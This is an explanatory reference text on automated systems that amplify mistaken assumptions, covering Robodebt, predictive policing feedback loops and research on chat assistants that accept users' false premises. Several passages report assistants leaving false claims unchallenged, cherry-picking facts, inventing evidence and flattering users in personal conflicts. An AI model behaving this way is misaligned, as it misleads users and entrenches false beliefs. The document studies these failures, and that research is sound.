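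In the health study, the software had scored every patient by the same method, so one comparison of scores with illnesses exposed the error, and changing what the software predicted removed most of it in testing. If thousands of doctors had each undervalued Black patients' needs in their own way, the bias would have been much harder to find and correct. But the researchers needed both the scores and the medical records, which few outsiders can access, and hospitals had been using the software without anyone publicly reporting the problem.

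Robodebt only partly supports the argument. Its uniformity made refunds easier, because the government could identify the debts that relied on averaging and cancel them all without judging each official's reasoning. But it could not easily calculate the correct debts, because averaging had replaced the fortnightly evidence needed to do so. Some people who had been overpaid therefore also had their debts cancelled.

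The error was also easy to find, as the department's own comparison showed in 2014, but averaging continued for five more years. People outside the department had more difficulty finding it, because debt notices did not explain the calculation and the tribunal's first-level decisions were unpublished. Services Australia expects to make fixed compensation payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

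The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changes that would make uniform rules easier to check. It said agencies that automate decisions should publish their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, explain the process in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. It also recommended that a public body have the power to audit automated decisions, and that the departments document the assumptions and data behind the savings they expect from compliance measures. According to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations in full or in principle in November 2023.

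If Human Services had published the averaging rule in 2015, any welfare adviser could have worked through the example of someone who spent 13 fortnights in a job and 13 on benefit before the first letters went out. Officials already knew that averaging gave wrong answers, so publishing the rule would have helped mainly by informing people who had a reason to object.

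## Assistants that accept a user's false premise

In Robodebt, officials chose the mistaken assumption and a computer applied it to everyone. A chat assistant receives mistaken assumptions from its users, often inside a question about something else. Someone who asks which hotel on the east bank of the Nile is nearest to the Great Sphinx assumes the Sphinx is east of the river, but it is to the west. Linguists call this a presupposition, a claim that a question takes for granted without asserting it.

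### Correcting, accepting or supporting the premise

An assistant can correct the traveller by telling her that the Sphinx is on the west bank. It can accept her premise and recommend an east-bank hotel. Or it can support the premise, for example by inventing a reason why the Egyptians built the Sphinx on the east bank. Supporting the premise clearly amplifies the mistake, because it gives the traveller a new argument for her false belief.

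Whether accepting the mistake amplifies it depends on what the traveller would have done without the assistant, as it did for the saver with the spreadsheet. If she would have picked a hotel from a printed list of east-bank addresses, she would have booked much the same room, and the assistant has only passed the mistake on. But the assistant has left her worse off if she would otherwise have phoned a travel agent in Cairo, who would have noticed the error.

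Acceptance can also make her more confident, because she may treat the lack of an objection as evidence. Suppose she is 70% sure of her premise. She expects the assistant to object to 80% of false premises and, by mistake, to 5% of true ones. If it doesn't object, Bayes' rule raises her confidence to

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 92%.

If the assistant actually objects to only 30% of false premises, the user should be just 76% confident in a premise it doesn't challenge. If she knew that it never objected, she would learn nothing from its silence. Users who expect an assistant to catch mistakes are therefore misled more when it misses one.

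### Five ways to ask about one claim

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how often assistants challenge false claims. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge that earlier researchers had labelled true, false or mixed. They put each claim into five questions, each assuming more strongly than the last that it was true. The Sphinx is one of their examples.

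| Level | What the user writes |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Asks the assistant to verify whether the Sphinx is east of the Nile |
| Mild | Has heard that it is, and asks to know more |
| Unequivocal | Calls the claim widely accepted, and asks for further evidence |
| Writing request | Mentions credible sources, and asks for help with an article confirming the claim |
| Writing demand | Tells the assistant to compile a comprehensive report confirming the claim |

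A language model then graded whether each answer agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or stayed neutral. An answer to a false claim counted as accurate only if it disagreed. The next table shows how often six models failed to disagree with false claims with reasoning switched on, meaning they wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Neutral | Mild | Unequivocal | Writing request | Writing demand |
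|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21% | 31% | 37% | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20% | 29% | 31% | 40% | 45% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 21% | 30% | 32% | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 21% | 29% | 33% | 39% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 22% | 26% | 32% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 21% | 24% | 30% | 41% |

The models left 26–42% of false claims unchallenged on average across all five levels, and 37–70% at the strongest level. These figures include neutral answers, so the models did not support every claim they left unchallenged. The averages also include the neutral questions, which presuppose nothing, and without those questions the range is 29–47%.

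The neutral column shows how often the models failed when the user simply asked whether the claim was true. The increase from left to right comes from the wording and is 16 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini, 25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49 for GPT-OSS 20B.

Stronger wording also made most models agree more often with true claims, so it pushed answers towards agreement whether or not the claim was true. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on true claims, for example, rose from 80% at the neutral level to 91% at the strongest.

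The two writing levels are harder to interpret, because a model that writes a one-sided article may simply be doing what the user asked. But the failure rate had already risen from 15–21% to 24–37% at the unequivocal level, where the user was still asking for information.

### Reasoning helps with falsehoods but can hurt with truths

Sathyanathan and colleagues ran the same questions with reasoning switched off or, for GPT-5 Mini, set to its minimum. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but it sometimes improved accuracy on false claims without improving it on true ones.

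| Model | True claims, without reasoning | True claims, with reasoning | False claims, without reasoning | False claims, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64.2% | 75.1% | 45.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 76.8% | 69.8% | 54.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80.0% | 77.3% | 59.7% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74.3% | 74.1% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
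| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2% | 86.2% | 68.6% | 73.7% |

All six models improved on false claims, but only GPT-OSS 20B and Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved on true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on false claims did fall at one level, the writing request, from 73.6% to 68.1%.

With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B's accuracy rose 12.5 points on false claims and fell 7 points on true ones. Its overall accuracy rose because the test contained roughly equal numbers of each. If fewer than about 36% of users' premises were false, the same changes would lower overall accuracy. With one false premise in four, it would fall by about 2 points. Reasoning could still be worthwhile in that case if failing to reject a falsehood does at least 1.7 times as much harm as failing to affirm a truth.

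Reasoning also made the models more decisive, which is a disadvantage when the evidence is mixed and the right answer is neutral. On mixed claims, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell from 25.7% to 7.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 18.5% to 5.0%. The two Qwen models improved slightly but stayed below 10%.

To find out how the failures happen, Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim, 60 from each of the four levels above neutral, along with the reasoning behind them. The reasoning included doubts in 57% of cases. In 82% of those cases, or nearly half of all 240, the model made small errors while assembling evidence for the claim, and later steps built on the errors until the answer was coherent, confident and wrong.

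In 43% of the cases, the reasoning showed the model selecting favourable facts, leaving out contrary ones or misrepresenting the facts it had. About 12% of the failures contained invented evidence, almost always at the two writing levels. Those levels made up half the sample, so roughly a quarter of their failures contained invented evidence. These are all forms of support, the response that most clearly amplifies a mistake, because the user supplied a bare claim and received an argument for it.

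Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that the models treat agreement as what the user wants, and that training them to reach a single final answer pushes them towards a confident conclusion. They did not test either explanation.

The study has other limits. It tested the models in December 2025 and January 2026, and developers have since released newer ones. A language model wrote most of the questions. The grader, GPT-OSS 20B, was also one of the models tested. When checked against human grades for 397 answers, it had an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.80 on neutral answers. A grader from a different model family mostly gave the same grades, so bias by GPT-OSS 20B towards its own answers probably does not explain the results.

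### Corrections that users miss

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and two sizes of Qwen 3.5. It turned wrong answers from multiple-choice exams into false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student mentioned the statement while asking for search terms to study with, or a professor mentioned it while asking for academic papers.

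The models challenged the false statement in 65.3% of their answers to students and professors. They generally did so less often than when the user asked whether the statement was true, although the gap was small for the Qwen 3.5 models. They also challenged a statement less often if the user attributed it to a textbook rather than to a friend. The 65.3% is not directly comparable with the results of Sathyanathan and colleagues, because the claims were different and any phrase of disagreement, however indirect, counted as a challenge. But it shows that newer models still have the problem.

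Many challenges were also easy to overlook. About 29% of all answers to students and professors mixed disagreement with praise or confirmation, usually with the praise or confirmation first. The answers averaged almost 47 lines, of which only two or three contained disagreement.

An experiment with 300 online workers tested whether such corrections change people's minds. English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of five false statements, read a model's answer about each, and rated the statements again. Participants saw one of four kinds of answer: an explicit correction, an indirect one, an indirect one that followed some affirmation, or affirmation alone.

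Among English and German speakers, only explicit corrections reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, English speakers judged the false statement inaccurate in only 46.7% of their final ratings, and German speakers in 43.8%. After indirect corrections, the figure was below 29% in both languages. Among Chinese speakers, only answers that affirmed first and then corrected indirectly significantly changed the ratings. Each combination of language and answer type had only about 25 people, so that difference may not appear in a larger study. The statements were also technical, and online workers may read differently from students who need to pass an exam.

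A grader that judges whether an answer as a whole disagrees with a claim would count many indirect corrections as successes. But for some readers, these answers may have much the same effect as answers that accept the premise.

### Whether a model's confidence reveals a false premise

An assistant might avoid accepting false premises by hesitating when it is unsure. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty can identify false presuppositions. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of those in the original collection contain a false presupposition. Wagner gave 500 questions with false presuppositions and 500 without to five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

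A detection method's AUROC score is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen question with a false presupposition as more suspect than a randomly chosen question without one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Signal | Detection score across the five models |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| A detector trained on measures of that confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
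| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether its answer was true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| The words in the question alone | 0.59 |
| A detector trained on the model's internal activity | 0.69–0.73 |
| A simpler measure of the same internal activity | 0.74–0.78 |

The models' confidence was almost useless for detecting questions with false premises. They answered these about as fluently as sound questions, and a crude detector that used only the words in the question did slightly better than one based on confidence. Asking the models directly about the premise slightly improved detection for most of them, but Qwen2.5-3B classified nearly every question as sound.

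The internal measures were better but still not very accurate. If suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width and the detection score is 0.75, a detector that catches 80% of false premises will also flag about 46% of sound questions. Out of 100 questions, 25 of them with false premises, it would flag 20 correctly and 34 mistakenly. Larger models may do better, but Wagner's results do not cover them.

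An experiment on Minerva-7B, an Italian model, suggests that a model can fail to correct a falsehood even when it has the right information. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) presented falsehoods about 25 facts in five ways. The model accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts when a prompt took it for granted and asked about something else, but for only one to four when a prompt asserted it and then asked for the truth. One small model and 25 facts cannot establish a general rule, but Sathyanathan and colleagues found a similar difference between neutral and loaded questions in larger models.

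### When the user's premise is that they were right

Many people ask assistants about quarrels and personal decisions, which no reference book can settle. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Their three experiments involved 2,405 people.

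The paper's preprint, which has the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), calls this behaviour social sycophancy, meaning that a model affirms the user's actions, viewpoint or self-image. A model can do this even when it contradicts what the user says. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, a reply that they did what was right for them disagrees with the statement but flatters the person. In an example quoted in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, a user asked about leaving rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up and criticised the park.

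The preprint describes three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for general advice. Human answers, taken from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 47% higher. The preprint's wording suggests a relative increase, which would give a rate of about 57%, but its chart seems to show a gap in percentage points, which would give 86%. The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on whether the writer is in the wrong. Members had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as deception, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

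The percentages for the first and third sets cover only answers that took an explicit position. For the harmful acts, the median model took one on just 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so a 47% endorsement rate would mean it explicitly approved of roughly one statement in ten. Cheng and colleagues say their findings also hold when they count implicit approval, which they regard as part of the same problem.

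In the preprint's first experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which the forum had judged the main character to be wrong. Each participant imagined being that character and read an AI response that either affirmed the character's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an assistant that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

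| Effect of the sycophantic AI compared with the other AI | Written conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rating of the response's quality | +9% | +9% |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologising, putting things right or changing one's behaviour. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. Its responses mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain why people became less willing to make amends, although Cheng and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory.

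The third experiment appeared in the final paper and again used written conflicts. According to The Decoder, neither using a neutral, machine-like tone nor labelling the response as AI-generated reduced the effect of sycophancy.

Both experiments in the preprint compared one AI with another, so they cannot show how participants would have felt without any AI. Some of the difference may come from the second AI persuading people that they were wrong, especially in the written conflicts, where it told them they were. Under this reference's definition, sycophancy still amplified the premise relative to a less agreeable tool. The effects were about half as large or less in the live chats, which are the more realistic test. Participants reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised.

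*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a response in Science, concludes that the findings establish a causal link between how developers align models and how people behave. The preprint's experiments do not quite show that, because they varied the responses people received rather than how developers train models, and they measured intentions, not behaviour. A link with training is still plausible, because people rated the sycophantic responses more highly and developers use such ratings in training, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

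### Whether forum verdicts are the right standard

Cheng and colleagues say that they are describing how common sycophancy is, not defining how a model should behave. They acknowledge that their human answers probably reflect American norms. A reply that seems too lenient to American Reddit users might seem normal elsewhere.

The second set of prompts also has a selection problem. It contains only posts whose writers were voted to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the writer is automatically zero. Some verdicts probably depended on who happened to vote, and a second group of readers would not judge every writer to be in the wrong again. If they sided with 10% of the writers, the models' 51% should be compared with 10% instead of zero, which would still leave a large gap.

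A forum verdict and the model's answer both rely on the writer's own account. People tend to describe their quarrels in their own favour, so a writer who still loses the vote may well have been in the wrong. In that respect, the verdicts are a cautious standard.

The most relevant comparison for judging amplification is with whoever the user would otherwise have consulted. Strangers on a forum that exists to pass judgement are probably harsher than most friends, who might well have taken the user's side too. Researchers could run a better test by giving a model each party's account of the same quarrel in separate conversations. They would not need a verdict on who was right, because a model that told both parties they were entirely in the right would be sycophantic by any moral standard.

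The experiments rely less on the forum. In the live chats, a sycophantic assistant made people more certain that they were right in conflicts that no forum users had voted on. Whether that did harm depends on whether they were wrong, which the researchers could not know. Someone who apologises too readily might benefit from being told that they did nothing wrong.

### What reduces sycophancy in use, and at what cost

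Users can reduce the problem by asking whether a claim is true before asking for anything based on it. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning rejected 84% of false claims when the question was neutral, compared with 76% when the user called the claim widely accepted. However, the model's accuracy on true claims was slightly lower with the neutral wording, at 80% compared with 86%. Users also have to notice an assumption before they can check it, which is difficult when it is part of a question about something else.

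When Wagner told a model to check every premise, it disputed sound premises as well as false ones, with 57% false challenges. Wagner then gave the instruction only for questions that the detector of internal activity had flagged, which tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

The model can also decline suspicious questions. With a strict threshold, Wagner obtained a statistical guarantee that four of the five models would each answer no more than 15% of questions with false presuppositions. But under that threshold the models answered at most a quarter of the sound questions, and one answered only 9%, too few for most people to keep using such an assistant.

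A simpler method starts the model's answer with the words "Wait a minute" and lets the model continue. *Pushback in a Haystack* tested it on 500 prompts per model and language, using both the English phrase and translations. The models challenged false statements more often, and in English some did so as often as when the user asked directly whether the statement was true. The phrase also reduced praise and indirect wording, but did not always eliminate them. However, some models also challenged true statements more often.

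Researchers can also intervene in a model's internal activity. Davide and Collovà tested this on 25 cases in which Minerva-7B had repeated a falsehood even though the true answer was detectable in its internal activity. Removing the part of that activity associated with the false word restored the correct answer in 11 cases, while removing a random part restored it in none. The method helps explain the failure, but an assistant could not use it in an ordinary conversation because somebody has to identify the false word first, and anyone who could do that could correct the user directly.

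## Tools whose output seems to confirm their own assumptions

Someone who becomes more certain of a belief after an assistant agrees with it may state it more firmly in the next message. If the assistant keeps agreeing, a long conversation can do more harm than any single reply.

A process has feedback when its output becomes part of its later input. Negative feedback reduces a deviation. For example, a thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature by turning the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Positive feedback enlarges a deviation, as when a microphone picks up sound from the loudspeaker it feeds and the sound grows into a howl.

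Positive feedback can level off on its own. If a change of 1 causes a further change of 0.5, which causes another of 0.25, and so on, the total never exceeds 2. But if every change causes a larger one, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

A tool seems to confirm a mistaken assumption when its output changes what people observe and someone then treats the observation as independent evidence. Suppose a shop's software predicts that nobody will buy umbrellas, so the manager stocks none. The shop sells no umbrellas that month, as predicted, but it would have sold none however many customers had wanted one. If the manager forgets this and enters the month's sales figures into the software as new evidence, the next prediction will be more confident.

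### Patrols that follow the crime record

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Some of those records come from residents' calls to the police, but others exist only because an officer was there to see the crime.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police department with one officer and two districts. An urn contains one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by district. Every day the department draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. The department wants to divide its patrols in proportion to crime, and it assumes that the record shows where crime happens.

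A simplified example, using averages instead of chance, shows how the loop works. Suppose a police department has recorded 60 incidents in district A and 40 in district B, and each round it divides 1,000 visits between them in proportion to the recorded totals. Crime is equally common in both districts, and officers find an incident on one visit in ten. They therefore record 60 incidents from 600 visits to A and 40 from 400 visits to B. After ten rounds, the totals are 660 and 440. The department has eleven times as much evidence as before, and it still seems to show that A has 50% more crime than B.

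With chance included, Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run split is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting counts. A's share usually ends up between 50% and 70% if the counts start at 60 and 40, but every split is equally likely if they start at one and one. An officer who chose a district at random each day would eventually learn that the rates were equal.

Now suppose that visits find crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. B should get 52% of the patrols but starts with 40%. In the first round, 600 visits to A find 60 incidents and 400 visits to B find 44. The next division of patrols depends on whether the department keeps its old records.

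| After round | B's share of patrols if the department keeps all records | B's share if it keeps only the latest round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 41% | 42% |
| 2 | 42% | 45% |
| 3 | 43% | 47% |
| 10 | 45% | 63% |
| 30 | 47% | 92% |

The department that discards old records corrects its original mistake in about five rounds, but then sends too many patrols to B. B's slightly higher crime rate brings it more patrols, which find more crime, which brings still more patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to the district with more crime, even when the rates are as close as 10% and 11%.

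The length of the long run depends on how many past records a department keeps. On these average figures, a department that kept every record would need more than 100 trillion incidents before B received 90% of its patrols, while one that kept only the latest round would need 28 rounds. The theorem is therefore much more worrying for software that relies on recent crime data.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated software with a limited memory, using figures from Oakland, California. The two districts with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every round. Estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 crimes a day. The first district should therefore have received 57% of the patrols, but its share rose to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

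Calls from residents limit the loop because, in the model, they do not depend on where the officer goes. If calls and police discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland district 60% of the patrols in the long run, which is still wrong, but only by about three percentage points.

### Discounting what the patrols were sent to find

Ensign and colleagues propose that the department discard some of the incidents its officers discover, and a larger share in districts that receive more patrols. If one of two districts receives 90% of patrols, the department drops each incident officers find there with 90% probability, and each incident they find in the other district with 10% probability. Incidents that residents call in don't need this correction.

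In the first round of the example above, A received 60% of the patrols and B 40%. The department therefore keeps 40% of A's 60 incidents, which is 24, and 60% of B's 44, which is 26.4. These numbers are in the ratio 10 to 11, the same as the crime rates. If the department adds only these incidents to its records each round, the split of patrols moves towards the correct one and stays there.

Dividing incidents by visits would use more of the data than discarding incidents does. Sixty incidents in 600 visits is 10%, and 44 in 400 is 11%. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample. The practical advantage of discarding incidents is that a department can do it without access to the software's internal workings. Ensign and colleagues tried discarding incidents with the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing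 software, in 300 simulations of a year each. The predictions fluctuated wildly without this filter but stayed around the correct ratio with it, although they were still noisy.

The correction removes only the effect of the number of visits. Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, but officers search twice as many people per visit in A and so find twice as much crime per visit. The corrected records will settle at twice as much crime in A as in the other district. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may fail if discovered and reported crime do not track true crime. A district without patrols also produces no discoveries to reweight, so the department would have to keep sending some officers to every district.

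The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, a district with more of them will have less crime to record, which is negative feedback. It can show what happens when patrols only find crime, but a real department has to know whether detection or deterrence has the stronger effect on recorded crime.

### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland figures came from an earlier simulation that the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac published in 2016. Isaac's doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), describes how they applied PredPol's algorithm to police records of drug crimes. In the algorithm, each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate in its part of the city, similar to how an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks.

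Lum and Isaac estimated where drug crime might be happening in Oakland by combining a national survey of drug use with a simulated population of the city. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, while recorded drug crime was concentrated in West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. The algorithm sent patrols mainly to the places in the police records and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Yet according to an American Mathematical Society article, estimated drug use was similar across groups and slightly higher among white people, at just over 15%.

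This disparity appeared even though Lum and Isaac had assumed that patrols would not lead to extra arrests, so it came from the original records, and the algorithm at least passed it on. To test for feedback, they added a 20% chance of discovering further crimes in a targeted area on any given day. The algorithm's predictions then increasingly concentrated crime in the areas it had already chosen. This second result is amplification, because the same biased records had a larger effect once discoveries entered the data.

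Critics objected that PredPol's software was not meant for drug crimes. Isaac replies that he and Lum chose drug crimes because the survey offered an independent comparison, and that a company lobbyist had told San Francisco police that PredPol could predict them. The estimates of drug use are also uncertain, but *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum and Isaac worked, points out that the feedback result does not depend on those estimates. If officers find additional crime where the algorithm sends them, even records that were representative at first will become unrepresentative.

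That argument is sound, but it does not show whether officers in a real city find enough extra crime to matter. The simulation used no predictions that police had acted on. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that independent empirical reviews were rare because companies had not released their raw data.

### What police data show

Part of the loop is well documented, namely that recorded drug crime depends heavily on where police look and what they choose to enforce. Isaac cites a study of New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their strategy. No algorithm was involved, and marijuana use almost certainly did not rise twentyfold.

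Calls from residents also depend partly on policing. Isaac also cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10% larger police force per head was associated with a 1.5% higher rate of reporting household thefts. Another study estimated that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. The first effect would strengthen the loop, while the second could weaken it by keeping crimes off the record.

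A randomised trial in Los Angeles provides the most direct field evidence. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed data from three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013 in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Each day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. An algorithm drew the map on some days and a human analyst on others, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm used reported crimes, mainly burglary and car crime.

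The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but recorded crime there was higher too. Arrests per crime were similar under both methods in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third (8.5% compared with 14.9%). Two of the paper's three authors were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

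These results count against the idea that algorithmic maps immediately produce more racially skewed arrests than an analyst's maps. They provide little evidence about a runaway loop, because the trial used both methods in the same divisions on different days, so crimes recorded on any day could influence later maps of either kind. A loop that built up over months would have affected both sides of the comparison. The trial also found that crime fell by 7.4% at average patrol levels on the algorithm's days. This suggests that deterrence may produce negative feedback, although the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm beat the analysts.

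Isaac reanalysed the trial using arrests per 100,000 residents of each group and found a significant increase in Black arrests inside the boxes. But his adjustment can't change the percentage increase for any group, because the same people lived in a division on both kinds of day. The increase seems to have become significant because he applied a test designed for counts to rates. He also compared arrests before and after the software's introduction, but he gives two divisions identical Black arrest rates and different percentage increases, so at least one of those results must be wrong. The simulations of Ensign and colleagues and of Lum and Isaac therefore remain plausible accounts of what could happen when software learns from police discoveries, but nobody has yet shown that it has happened in the field.

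### People who learn from a model trained on people

Researchers can follow a bias from people to a machine and back in laboratory experiments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

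The researchers trained a neural network on those 5,000 judgements and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65% of them as more sad. When they trained the same kind of network on correct labels, it was 96% accurate and showed almost no bias, so the first network's bias came from the human judgements.

The bias grew because the judgements were noisy as well as biased. Suppose labels are assigned at random, with 53% of them "sad". A network trained to predict them can't learn anything from the faces, so it is most accurate if it always answers "sad", which is right 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot tested this case, and the network labelled every set of faces sad. When they instead took correct labels and switched just enough to create the same 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

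A new group of 50 people then did the task. Before seeing the network's answers, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the next stage, they answered each set, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Over six blocks of trials, their initial answers shifted towards the network's bias.

| Judgements | Share "more sad" (correct: 50%) |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53% |
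| Network trained on their judgements | 65% |
| New group, before seeing the network's answers | 50% |
| New group, average while seeing them | 56% |
| New group, last block | 61% |

People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change, at 51.5% compared with 50.6% beforehand. Two other groups were mistaken about the source of the answers, and both reached 55% in the last block. One saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person, and the other saw human answers but thought they came from an AI. Both the network's stronger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI therefore seem to have contributed.

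An accurate algorithm had the opposite effect. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. After they had worked with an algorithm that always gave the correct answer, the average error in their estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants answered before they saw the algorithm's response, so they were not simply copying it. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the effects were equally strong.

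The third experiment, with 100 people, used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After one group looked at some of these pictures, they picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. The other group looked at abstract patterns instead and showed no significant change.

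Glickman and Sharot describe their results as a feedback loop, but their experiments covered only one cycle of it. They did not train a second network on the judgements of the people who had learned from the first. They also did not measure how long the learned bias lasted, so it may have worn off. The network trained on human judgements was right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the people who supplied them, even though its mistakes leaned more heavily in one direction.

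### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

A conversation can repeat this loop many times within an hour. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who wants to know whether a claim is true, such as whether vaccines are safe. She starts out 50% confident that it is. In each round she states an opinion, and the more confident she is in one side, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot then looks up two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise points away from it.

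In an impartial reply, the chatbot reports one of the two facts at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever will most increase the user's belief in the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make something up. The model's main setting is the share of replies that are sycophantic. A study cited by Chandra and colleagues put that share at 50% to 70% for leading chatbots.

The user applies Bayes' rule perfectly but assumes that every reply is impartial. Each fact in favour of a side therefore multiplies that side's odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One fact raises her confidence from 50% to 60%, a second raises it to 69%, and a lead of 12 facts raises it above 99%. Chandra and colleagues count that level of confidence in a false belief as a catastrophic spiral.

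Suppose half the replies are sycophantic, and write *p* for her confidence in the false claim. The chance that the next reply supports the false claim is

0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × 0.4.

At 50% confidence this is 45%, so the conversation tends to bring her back to the truth. Above 60% confidence it exceeds 50%, and the conversation tends to push her further from it. One unlucky fact at the start is enough to raise her confidence to 60%.

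Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. False certainty was very rare with an impartial chatbot, significantly more common when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and present in 50% of conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled simulated users, but less often.

The model is simple enough to solve exactly if the conversation has no time limit. The next table gives the resulting chance that the user ever becomes 99% sure of the false claim. The last column is for a chatbot that reports only true facts.

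| Sycophantic replies | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 80% | 44% | 12% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

### Truthful replies and warned users

A truthful chatbot can still mislead the user by choosing which truths to report. When it has two facts to choose from, at least one will support a false belief 64% of the time, and the chatbot can report that one. If it chose impartially, it would report a fact supporting the false belief only 40% of the time. The user assumes the fact was chosen at random and gives it full weight.

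Truthfulness helps in the table mainly because the chatbot has only two facts to choose from. If it had ten, at least one would support the false belief 99.4% of the time, and choosing which true facts to report would reinforce the belief almost as well as making facts up. A chatbot that can search the web has far more than ten facts to choose from.

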